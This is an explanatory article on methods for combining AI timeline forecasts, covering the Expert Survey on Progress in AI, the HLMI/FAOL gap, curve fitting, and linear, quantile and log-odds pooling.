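# Combining AI timeline forecasts: mean or median, past-error weights, and weights that change with the forecast horizon

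## What it means to combine AI timeline forecasts

An AI timeline forecast gives the probability that a milestone in artificial intelligence will have happened by each of several dates, or the date by which it has a given probability. Researchers, forecasting platforms and individual writers publish many forecasts that disagree by decades. Even forecasts from one survey can differ that much. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016, includes questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could take over every occupation. In the latest round, which researchers answered in December 2024, the pooled forecast reached 50% in 2042 for HLMI and in 2098 for FAOL, according to a Hungarian news report,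 Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Combining forecasts means computing one forecast from several, most simply by averaging them. Economists, meteorologists and epidemiologists have tested this and many other methods on thousands of forecasts, comparing the results with what happened. There is almost no such record for AI milestones, so the question is how much of each method still works when nobody can check predictions against outcomes.

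### One forecast as a curve

A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten contains a compact example. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* attaches three probabilities to it:

| By the year | Chance that AGI has arrived | Chance left for later years, or never |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 75% |
| 2034 | 50% | 50% |
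| 2045 | 75% | 25% |

On a chart with years along the bottom and probabilities up the side, a smooth rising line through the three points is a cumulative distribution function, or CDF. For each date, it gives the probability that the milestone has happened by then. It can never fall, because a milestone that has happened by 2034 has also happened by 2045.

A reader can use the curve to find the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. The ESPAI uses both approaches. In the 2023 round, half the respondents to the HLMI question gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the probability for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts then fitted a curve to each of the 1,714 responses and took the mean of the curves. The mean curve passed 50% in 2047.

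Newspapers tend to print only the year 2047, which leaves out the rest of the pooled curve. That curve already reaches 10% in 2027, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that round. The 10% figure is more useful than the 2047 date to someone planning for the next few years.

One person's curve can be wide because that person is unsure, while a group's pooled curve can also be wide because its members are each fairly sure of different dates. These two kinds of spread are easy to confuse. A later analysis of the survey, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows this disagreement by shading the band that holds the middle half of the individual curves.

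### Errors, and how they scatter

The *forecast horizon* is the time between the day someone makes a forecast and the date it speaks about. An answer of 2042, given at the end of 2024, has a horizon of about 18 years. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "time horizon" for something unrelated: the length of task that a system can complete.)

The *forecast error* is the actual date minus the forecast date. If the forecast was 2036 and the milestone arrives in 2030, the error is −6 years. A negative error means the milestone came earlier than forecast.

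*Variance* measures how widely errors scatter. It is the average of the squared distances between each error and the average error. Errors of −2, 0 and +2 years have a variance of about 2.7, while errors of −10, 0 and +10 years have a variance of about 67. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in years rather than squared years. It is about 1.6 years in the first example and 8.2 in the second.

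*Correlation* is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two forecasters' errors move together. Two people who rely on the same projection of chip production will usually both be too early or both be too late, and the correlation of their errors will be close to +1.

*Skew* means that the errors have a longer tail on one side. Errors of −4, −2, 0, +3 and +28 years have a median of 0 but a mean of +5, because one milestone came very late. The blog's curve is also somewhat skewed. If the curve is right and someone uses its midpoint, 2034, as a single forecast date, there is a one in four chance of an error of −7 years or lower and a one in four chance of an error above +11 years.

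### Why an average can beat most of its members

Averaging two forecast dates cancels error only when the forecasts miss on opposite sides of the true date. If one forecaster's error is −6 years and another's is +4, the average has an error of −1, smaller than either forecaster's. If the errors are +4 and +6, the average is off by +5, so averaging has helped very little.

The standard illustration is a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where 787 people guessed the dressed weight of an ox for a prize. Galton (1907) published the guesses in *Vox Populi*. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, corrected the figures from the archive and found that the ox's weight and the mean guess were both 1,197 pounds. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, but the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in the mean.

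A little algebra shows how far this can go. Take *n* forecasters who are right on average, whose errors all have the same variance σ², and whose errors have the same correlation ρ for every pair. Then

variance of the average's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term, because the first does not depend on *n*. Suppose each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of ten years. If the errors are uncorrelated, the error of the average of 25 forecasts has a standard deviation of two years. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the standard deviation is 7.2 years, and a million forecasters would only bring it down to 7.1.

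The formula also implies that, whatever the correlation, averaging three forecasts removes two thirds of the variance that averaging can remove, and averaging ten removes nine tenths. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) cites two older results that agree with this. Libby and Blashfield found that most of the improvement came from the first two or three forecasts, and Hogarth advised consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, with more of them the more they differ. The latest ESPAI had 1,580 respondents, far more than are needed for individual errors to cancel. So large a sample helps measure what the surveyed researchers think, but it does very little to reduce an error they share.

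Forecasters usually share mistakes. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, point out that forecasts seldom fall neatly on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters tend to work from overlapping information with similar methods. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that forecasting communities and AI laboratories also share networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Nobody can measure ρ for AGI forecasts, but a value near zero would be surprising. The formula also assumes that the forecasters are right on average. If their forecasts for the milestone are ten years too late on average, the mean will be ten years too late, however many forecasters there are.

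The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors, even when all the forecasts miss in the same direction. With errors of +4 and +6, the two figures are 25 and 26, so the gain is tiny. By this measure, averaging dates is never worse than picking one forecaster at random. It can be worse than picking the best forecaster, but the guarantee is more useful than it may seem because nobody knows who the best forecaster is until the milestone happens.

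### From the ox to modern reviews

Galton was more interested in voting than in forecasting. He took the median guess as the voice of the people, since a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. According to Wallis's corrected figures, the median missed by 11 pounds. The idea of combining estimates is older. Clemen traces it to Laplace, who early in the nineteenth century derived a formula for combining two estimates of the same quantity. Laplace judged the formula unusable because he did not know how the errors were distributed, and forecasters of AI milestones have much the same problem.

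Modern work on combining forecasts starts with *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), which used two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Granger (2001) later recalled that a simple average of the two had beaten both, which raised the question of whether a weighted average would do better still. Bates and Granger set the weights from each forecast's past errors and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either original. The economist Graham Elliott compares combining forecasts that do not all fail at once to building an investment portfolio from shares that do not all fall at once.

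Twenty years later, Clemen reviewed more than 200 publications on combining forecasts. Nearly all the results showed that combining raises accuracy, and simple averages often did as well as more complex methods. In a competition on 1,001 economic time series, for instance, the organisers tried two ways of combining, and the simple average did better. Wang and colleagues reviewed a much larger literature in 2022 and still found simple averages hard to beat. Equal weights often outperform weights that should in theory be more accurate, which forecasting researchers call the *forecast combination puzzle*.

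### What sets AI milestones apart

Researchers developed the methods in this history using series such as passenger numbers, inflation and, more recently, epidemic deaths. Three features of AI milestones make it risky to apply these methods unchanged.

Each milestone happens only once. A forecaster of monthly inflation, by contrast, collects twelve errors a year, and after some years there are enough to compare one forecaster with another. AGI is, as Sarma and colleagues put it, "a one-time event that has not occurred", so no one can rank forecasters by how well they predicted it. (Language models drafted most of the text of their report and researchers checked it, but this point holds whoever wrote it.) Wallis makes the same point about the weight-judging contest, which had only one ox and so no past errors from which to calculate weights for the guesses.

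An AI milestone may also never happen, so its probability curve can level off below 100%, whereas next month's inflation will have some value. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported in October 2026 that 3.9% of the 103 researchers surveyed by the publication Cybernews answered that AGI cannot be achieved. That is four people, and 22.3% of the same group thought that AGI already exists, so the 3.9% is weak evidence about the true odds. If a forecaster gives "never" any probability, however small, the mean of that forecaster's dates is infinite, but the median is finite as long as the curve passes 50%.

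Until a milestone happens, we know only a lower bound on its date. Statisticians call this *censoring*. If a milestone has not happened by late 2026, a forecast of 2020 already has an error of at least +6 years, but a forecast of 2034 could still be correct.

The last feature is that the date has an earliest possible value but no latest one. Somebody who answered 2042 at the end of 2024 can't have an error below −18 years, because the milestone had not happened when they answered, but their error has no upper limit. Epidemic forecasters face a milder form of this, since a count of deaths can't fall below zero but can rise very high, though they see the count within weeks.

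The early limit also moves as time passes. Suppose 2027 passes without AGI and the blog's forecaster learns nothing else. The forecast had given AGI a 25% chance of arriving by then. With that possibility ruled out, the chance of AGI by 2034 falls from 50% to about 33%, and the midpoint moves to around 2039 or 2040 (drawing a straight line between the points for 2034 and 2045). So two forecasts from different years can differ even when the forecasters hold the same view of AI, and pooling them without adjustment mixes old information with new.

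Anyone who wants one estimate out of several forecasts has to settle these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Do the forecasts concern the same milestone, under the same conditions and as of the same day?
2. Should one average the probabilities at each date, the odds, or the dates at each probability?
3. Is the right average a mean, a median, or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme forecasts?
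4. Should every forecast count equally, or should past errors set the weights?
5. Should a forecaster who gets more weight for 2028 also get more weight for 2060?
6. Where can errors come from, if the milestone itself has not produced any?
7. How can one tell whether a combined forecast, one's own or a published one, is any good?

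## Putting the forecasts on the same question before combining them

The average of a 2047 forecast and a 2116 forecast is about 2081, but that year is meaningful only if both forecasts are for the same event, rest on the same assumptions and were made around the same date. Formulas for combining forecasts don't include this check, so someone has to do it by hand first.

### Two questions that ought to have one answer

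Both years come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI, 2023), which asked some researchers about HLMI (every task) and others about FAOL (every occupation). Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption, and leave out aspects of work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the pooled answers put FAOL 69 years after HLMI.

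The gap between HLMI and FAOL has existed since the survey began. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round the pooled forecast reached 50% after 45 years for HLMI and after 122 years for FAOL. The latest round's dates, 2042 and 2098, are only 56 years apart, but the ratio between the waiting times has barely changed since 2023. Counted from when respondents answered, FAOL was about four times as far away as HLMI in both rounds (93 years against 24 in 2023, and 74 against 18 in the latest). According to Portfolio, the survey team still doesn't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the wording may explain part of it.

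*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* points out that the HLMI and FAOL questions differ in more than the word "occupation". Only the HLMI question instructed respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and then did the same for an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. They may well have answered the FAOL question with that hard-to-automate occupation in mind.

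The instruction about disruption can't explain much of the gap. In AI Impacts' rerun of the survey's method, the FAOL curve reaches only 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is past 50%. If the two milestones are otherwise the same, respondents would have to think that a disruption has at least a 60% chance of preventing full automation through 2051. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi took the answers literally and asked whether researchers really expect people to have AI that does everything better than they do and then not use it to automate all work for several generations, and it is hard to believe that many do.

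Tom Adamczewski, who wrote the later analysis for AI Impacts, treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and wants the survey to report one answer. He argues that people will spread a single number anyway, and that publishing two lets them pick the one they like. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both milestones, and the rest gave neither. He also notes that the survey's authors already merge two question formats that produce very different dates, so anyone who objects to pooling across wordings should object to that too. His pooled forecast gives both milestones equal weight and takes the median across respondents, reaching a probability of 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

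The equal weight is also the weak point, because nobody has evidence that FAOL answers deserve half the weight, and the two curves are so far apart that the weight largely decides the result. Putting all the weight on HLMI gives a date in the 2040s and putting it all on FAOL gives one after 2100, so 2073 is roughly halfway between them. Mixing the two cancels error only if one wording makes people answer too early and the other too late. If FAOL answers are too late because respondents had the last job in mind, adding them makes a good HLMI forecast worse. And if HLMI and FAOL are different events, the pooled curve gives the probability of neither. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in this step, and he grants that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

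Keeping the two ESPAI questions separate seems better when combining the survey with other forecasts. Whoever is combining them can choose the milestone first, use the ESPAI question that matches it, and then rerun the pool with the other question to see how much the result depends on that choice.

Forecasts also depend on the threshold within a definition. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecasts gave AI an even chance of being able to automate 90% of human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. The gap between the Astral Codex Ten definition of AGI (90% of knowledge-work jobs) and HLMI (every task) is at least as wide as the gap between those two thresholds, so averaging dates for the two would be a mistake. HLMI forecasts are still of some use, because machines that can do every task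 can also do 90% of knowledge work. A person's probability of HLMI by 2040 is therefore a lower bound on their probability of the looser AGI by then.

Vague definitions are harder to correct for. According to Playtech, the Cybernews survey defined AGI as a system that can do "a wide range" of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Some of the researchers who answered that AGI already exists may simply have had a shorter list of tasks in mind than the others did.

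Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement between forecasts, and combining the forecasts is meant to deal with what remains. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### How the form of the question moves the date

AI Impacts calls the ESPAI questions that ask for years *fixed-probabilities* and those that ask for probabilities *fixed-years*. Each respondent got one format at random, so the two groups should hold about the same views, and a large difference between their answers must come from the format.

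For HLMI, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 50% date 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away in the fixed-years group. This 17-year difference between question formats is larger than the 13-year change in the survey's overall 50% date between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

The two groups' answers about retail salespeople, which AI Impacts plots in detail, overlap little. The fixed-years respondents gave the probability that machines could do the job by 2043, and their median answer was 50%. The fixed-probabilities respondents named the year in which the probability reaches 50%, and about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier. The fixed-years group's median probability for 2073 was 90%, while at least 85% of the other group put the 90% date well before 2073.

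The raw answers on HLMI and FAOL follow the same pattern, before anybody has fitted a curve to them:

| Median answer in the 2023 ESPAI | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the probability is 10%, 50% and 90% | 5, 20 and 50 | 40, 70 and 100 |
| Probability within 10 and 20 years | 10% and 30% | 0% and 2% |
| Probability at the longest horizon | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

In the HLMI column, one group's 50% comes at 20 years and the other's at 40. (The longest horizons differ because of a slip in the first survey, where the HLMI question had 40 years instead of 50. AI Impacts kept the slip so that later rounds would stay comparable.)

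Nobody knows which format gets people closer to the truth, so there is no correction to apply. ESPAI merges the two groups, which are nearly equal in size. This is a reasonable hedge, but ESPAI's published date isn't comparable with the date from a survey that used only one format. If people in a new survey are only asked to name the year in which the probability of HLMI reaches 50%, the fair comparison is with the half of the 2023 ESPAI that used that format, where the answer was 17 years away, around 2040, and not with the published date of 2047.

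### Conditions, and the chance of "never"

Some forecasts are conditional and need adjusting before they are combined with unconditional ones. The HLMI forecast, for example, assumes no major disruption to science. If there is a 10% chance of a war or collapse that would prevent HLMI before 2047, the survey's 50% by 2047 becomes 0.9 × 50%, or 45%.

Forecasts from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute need a bigger correction. The institute surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports their answers about AGI from April and May 2026. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast for the year this will happen, assuming it does, was 2050.

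Anyone who quotes 2050 alone drops the other 20%. Write *C*(*t*) for the conditional curve, meaning the probability that AGI has arrived by year *t* if it arrives before 2100 at all. Then

probability of AGI by year *t* = 0.8 × *C*(*t*)

In 2050 the conditional curve *C*(*t*) is at 50%, so the unconditional probability is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The unconditional median comes later, when *C*(*t*) reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%.

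The two published figures only narrow down which year that is. The conditional curve must rise from 50% in 2050 to 100% by 2100, because it covers only cases in which AGI arrives by then. A straight line between those points passes 62.5% in about 2062. If arrival gets less likely with each year after 2050, the curve rises faster at first and lies above the line, so the median falls between 2050 and 2062. If the panel had given AGI less than a 50% chance before 2100, there would be no median year this century.

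There is a catch in the 40%. It is the product of two medians, and the panelist with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other. Take three invented panelists:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, just as in the real panel, and their product is 40%. But each person's own probability for 2050 is the product of their two answers, and the median of those products is 20%. It is therefore safer to multiply each person's answers before pooling them. Someone who has only the published medians can't do this, and should treat the 40% as approximate.

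ESPAI deals with "never" differently. Respondents could type it instead of a number of years, and AI Impacts recorded it as 100,000,000 years in 2023 and as the largest number anyone else had given in 2022. The exact figure makes no difference to a pool that averages probabilities, because either way the respondent adds nothing to the curve in any year of interest. But it makes an average of the years themselves useless. For the 90% date of FAOL, the median answer in the table above is 100 years, while the mean is about a million, which is what one "never" in a hundred responses would produce.

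Forecasts that give some probability to "never" are easiest to combine in two separate parts. The first is the probability that the milestone happens by some far date, using the same date for every source. The second is the curve of cumulative probability over time, given that the milestone happens by that date. Multiplying the two gives a curve that levels off at the probability the forecaster intended.

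### From three stated points to a curve

Pooling forecasts requires each forecaster's probability at every date, but survey respondents give only three points, and the two question formats yield different ones. Whoever combines the forecasts therefore has to fit a curve to each respondent's points.

AI Impacts has used the gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative and that have a long right tail. Two numbers set the curve's shape and scale. By adjusting them, a curve can be made to pass exactly through two points but usually not three, so AI Impacts chose the pair that minimizes the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities.

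Fitting a curve to a respondent's three points usually works tolerably, but AI Impacts found that the fit is very poor for more than 15% of respondents. In those cases, the curve passes through two of the points but far from the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% probability after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777.

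Squared gaps hardly register such a change, because moving from 90% to 99.98% is a gap of only ten percentage points, no worse than moving from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski recommends a different measure of misfit, the log loss. For a stated probability *p* and a fitted probability *q* it is

−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(*p*‖*q*), measures how much a forecast changes when its probability moves from *p* to *q*. It is zero when *q* equals *p*, and it rises steeply when *q* gets close to 0 or 1 and *p* does not. By this measure, the move from 90% to 99.98% is about 26 times as large as the move from 50% to 60%.

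Adamczewski then replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The mathematics behind them is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves. The individual curves improved, but the pooled curve barely moved. Switching to log loss or to other standard families of curves also made little difference. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, except that most of the gamma fits were already acceptable.

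Simple averaging probably explains a good part of it. If 15% of the curves are ten points too high at some date and the rest are accurate, the mean is only 1.5 points too high, and curves that are too low will offset some of that. The error in the mean stays small because there are hundreds of respondents. In a pool of four forecasts, one curve that is off by ten points moves the mean by 2.5 points, so it is worth using curves that pass through every stated point, even if they are just straight lines between the points.

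No method has data beyond the last point a forecaster stated, which makes the FAOL date look unreliable. In the fixed-years format, the median probability of FAOL at 50 years was 10%. So for more than half of the people asked in that format, the date at which FAOL becomes 50% likely comes from the fitted curve and lies beyond every date they considered. Different families of curves may agree on that date, but they all extrapolate from the same low probabilities. This is another reason not to give FAOL half the weight in a pool.

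Gamma curves also tend to misrepresent answers of "never", because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. If a respondent gives dates for 10% and 50% and answers "never" for 90%, no gamma curve comes near all three points, and a least-squares fit will probably miss the "never" answer.

### Old forecasts and copied ones

The blog's 50% for 2034 would fall to about 33% if 2027 passed without AGI. In general, if *F* is the original curve and the milestone has not happened by year *s*, the updated probability for a later year *t* is

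(*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *F*(*s*))

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the chance of HLMI by 2047 falls to (50 − 10)/90, or about 44%.

This correction puts old and new forecasts on the same day, but it can only push dates later, and in recent years forecasters have moved their dates earlier. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. News about AI affected these dates more than the passage of time did. Correcting an old forecast only for elapsed time can therefore move it further from what the same forecaster would say today. It is better to replace the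 old forecast with that forecaster's latest one. If there isn't one, it is better to leave the old forecast out, or at least to pool the forecasts with and without it.

A forecast can be older than its publication date suggests, so the date to record is the one on which people gave their answers. The latest ESPAI came out in September 2026 with answers that were 21 months old. Sarma and colleagues, writing early that year, still had to use the 2023 round as the most recent large survey. Other forecasters publish much more often. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes a November 2026 timelines update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under the heading "Q3.5". A group that updates between quarters can make a pool out of date within weeks.

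Using only the newest forecast from each source also removes one kind of double counting. The four ESPAI rounds (AI Impacts, *FAQ*) draw on the same research community, and many researchers have answered more than one. Pooling all four rounds would count that community four times and give most of the weight to views its members have since changed.

Copies from other sources are harder to spot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reviews other forecasts, including a median of 2040 from Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and a median of 2052 from the "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computing power AI will need by comparison with brains and evolution. Cotra built that model, and 2040 is her later revision, so a pool that includes both forecasts counts her twice.

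Copies of a forecast add no new information, but counting them separately can change the combined result a great deal. Suppose three forecasters independently give 2035, 2050 and 2060. The median is 2050 and the mean is about 2048. If two newsletters repeat the first forecast and somebody enters them as separate sources, the median drops to 2035 and the mean to 2043.

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are probably less independent than Sarma and colleagues assume when they take the methods' common shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. People who forecast on a public platform can read the surveys and the models first, and survey respondents can look at the platform. An analyst who finds an outright copy can drop it and keep the original. A forecaster who read Metaculus and then moved two years away from it has added some information, but much less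 than an independent forecaster would have. How much less depends on how strongly the forecaster's errors correlate with those of Metaculus.

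## Choosing whether to average probabilities, odds or dates

Two forecasters can agree on what counts as AGI while one gives it a 1% chance of arriving by 2035 and the other gives it 60%. The mean of those probabilities is 30.5%, but taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 11%. Both methods weight the forecasters equally, and which one makes sense depends on why they disagree.

### Three averages on one chart

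A chart of the two forecasters' CDFs has years on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis. AI Impacts calls a method vertical if it combines the probabilities at a given year, and horizontal if it combines the years at a given probability.

The *linear pool* is vertical. Draw an upright line at 2035, mark the points where it crosses the two curves (1% and 60%), and put a new mark halfway between them. Doing this for every year traces the pooled curve. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is forecaster *i*'s probability for year *t*, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, then

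*F*(*t*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ(*t*)

ESPAI's published dates come from a linear pool with equal weights.

The *geometric mean of odds* uses the same upright line with a different ruler. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 60% means odds of 1.5 and 1% means odds of about 0.0101. Writing *o*ᵢ for each forecaster's odds,

pooled odds = *o*₁^*w*₁ × *o*₂^*w*₂ × … × *o*ₙ^*w*ₙ

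pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

With two equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of 0.0101 × 1.5, or 0.123, which is a probability of 11%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result, so many papers call the method logarithmic pooling. On the chart, this is the same as stretching the vertical scale near 0% and 100%, until the step from 1% to 10% is as long as the step from 10% to 55%, and then taking the point halfway between the two forecasts.

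*Quantile averaging* is horizontal. Draw a level line at 50%, read off the year in which it crosses each curve, and average the years. If *Q*ᵢ(*p*) is the year in which forecaster *i*'s curve reaches probability *p*, then

*Q*(*p*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*Q*₂(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*Q*ₙ(*p*)

*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes averaging cumulative probability curves along a slanted line, as a compromise between averaging probabilities (vertically) and averaging dates (horizontally).

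### Two forecasters twenty years apart

The methods differ more visibly on whole curves. Let one forecaster's dates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 2035 and the other's follow one centred on 2055, each with a standard deviation of five years. The probabilities of arrival by each year are then:

| By the year | Earlier forecaster | Later forecaster | Linear pool | Quantile average | Geometric mean of odds |
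|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50% | under 0.1% | 25% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 2040 | 84% | 0.1% | 42% | 16% | 8% |
| 2045 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 99.9% | 16% | 58% | 84% | 92% |
| 2055 | almost 100% | 50% | 75% | 98% | 99% |

All three pools reach 50% in 2045, so comparing only their midpoints would show no difference. But the linear pool has two peaks, one around 2035 and one around 2055, with a flat stretch between them. The quantile average has a single peak at 2045, a date that both forecasters thought unlikely. Each forecaster gave the decade from 2040 to 2050 about a 16% chance, as does the linear pool, but the quantile average gives it 68%.

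Wang and colleagues give the formula behind the linear pool's width:

variance of the linear pool = average of the forecasters' variances + variance of their mean dates

Here that is 25 + 100 = 125, which makes the standard deviation about 11 years. The quantile average keeps a standard deviation of five years, as if the forecasters agreed. According to *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) showed that the two pools always have the same mean and that the quantile average never has the larger variance. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) pools two bell curves of different widths and finds that the quantile average generally has thinner tails than either original curve.

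The result of a geometric pool depends on how one divides up the possible outcomes, as Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling*. The odds column in the table treats "has it happened by this year?" as a separate yes-or-no question for each year. One could instead treat each possible arrival year as its own outcome, take the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for it, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. For these two curves, the second version matches the quantile average exactly, so it gives 16% by 2040 instead of 8%. Anyone who publishes a pool of odds should state which version they used. The linear pool is the same either way.

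Quantile averaging has a different problem, which is worse for AI milestones than for most things people forecast. The pooled curve can't rise above the level where the lowest individual curve flattens out. If one person's curve levels off at 70%, it never reaches 80%, so the group has no average year for 80%, even if everyone else's curve climbs to 99%. Very late dates distort the average nearly as much as "never" does. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median answer for when HLMI becomes 50% likely was 20 years away, while the mean was about 1,300 years away, even though nobody answered "never" to that question.

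Pooling the chance of "never" separately partly fixes this, because the quantile averaging then uses only curves that reach 100%. A few conditional dates centuries away can still make the average much later.

### How wide a pool ought to be

A narrow pool is only an improvement if the forecasters' confidence is justified. Forecasters are *calibrated* if the events to which they give 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. They are *overconfident* if their probabilities are too extreme or their ranges of dates too narrow, and *underconfident* if their probabilities are too moderate or their ranges too wide.

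Averaging calibrated forecasts produces an underconfident forecast. For example, if an event starts with a 50% chance of happening and two forecasters each receive an independent clue that is right 80% of the time, each will forecast either 80% or 20% and be perfectly calibrated. When both forecast 80%, their average is also 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time because two independent clues agree.

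Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that this holds for weighted means of probabilities in general, according to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2024). For forecasts of a quantity such as a date, *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) finds that the linear pool is underconfident by twice the forecasters' expected disagreement. It also finds that quantile averaging is better calibrated, but still not satisfactory.

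These results assume that the individual forecasts are about right in width. If forecasters are overconfident, the linear pool's extra width may correct for it. Wang and colleagues credit Hora (2004) with showing that a linear pool of overconfident forecasts can be better calibrated than its members. This doesn't always work, because pooling adds little width when the forecasters all name similar dates. Quantile averaging doesn't add this width, and *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* warns that averaging the quantiles of overly narrow forecasts can produce an overly narrow pool. Because the recommendations in the literature conflict, that paper suggests choosing the method based on the data in each application.

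There is no such data for AI milestones, but ESPAI contains a strong hint of overconfidence. AI Impacts found that the respondents' curves for FAOL fall into two clusters for 2080 and 2100, one near 0% and one near 100%. The two clusters can't both be right about the same event, so at least one large group of researchers is badly overconfident, unless the fitted curves exaggerate what they believe. That favours the linear pool for this survey, because a pool narrower than the respondents' accuracy justifies would be harder to defend.

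Statisticians can also adjust the width after pooling. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that passing the linear pool through a beta distribution can correct its excess width. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, tried this on forecasts of autumn's first hard freeze. They also tried pooling hazards, the chances that the freeze comes on a given day if it has not come before. They set the beta correction's two extra parameters from past forecasts and outcomes, and no such record exists for AGI.

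### The case for averaging odds

The linear pool barely changes when a small probability becomes a tiny one. If the sceptic in the opening example says 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean falls only from 30.5% to about 30%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 11% to under 4%. A forecaster should need a lot of evidence to go from 1% to 0.1%, roughly enough to make the milestone ten times less likely, and it seems wasteful to ignore that evidence.

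Neyman and Roughgarden make this argument for calibrated forecasters in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*. One of their examples can be restated with dates. Divide the future into three periods: before 2035, from 2035 to 2050, and later or never. One forecaster gives the first period only 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A second forecaster almost rules out the middle period and splits the rest evenly between the first and the last. If both have good reasons, only the last period is left. Logarithmic pooling gives it about 95%, whereas linear pooling gives it 50% and each of the other two periods 25%.

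The method is also consistent with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose a new result is four times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. Each forecaster should multiply their odds by four, which moves one from 1% to about 4% and the other from 60% to about 86%. Pooling these new forecasts by odds gives 33%, and so does multiplying the old pooled odds by four. This property, that the order of updating and pooling makes no difference, is called *external Bayesianity*. The linear pool lacks it, giving 45% if the forecasters update first and 64% if their forecasts are pooled first.

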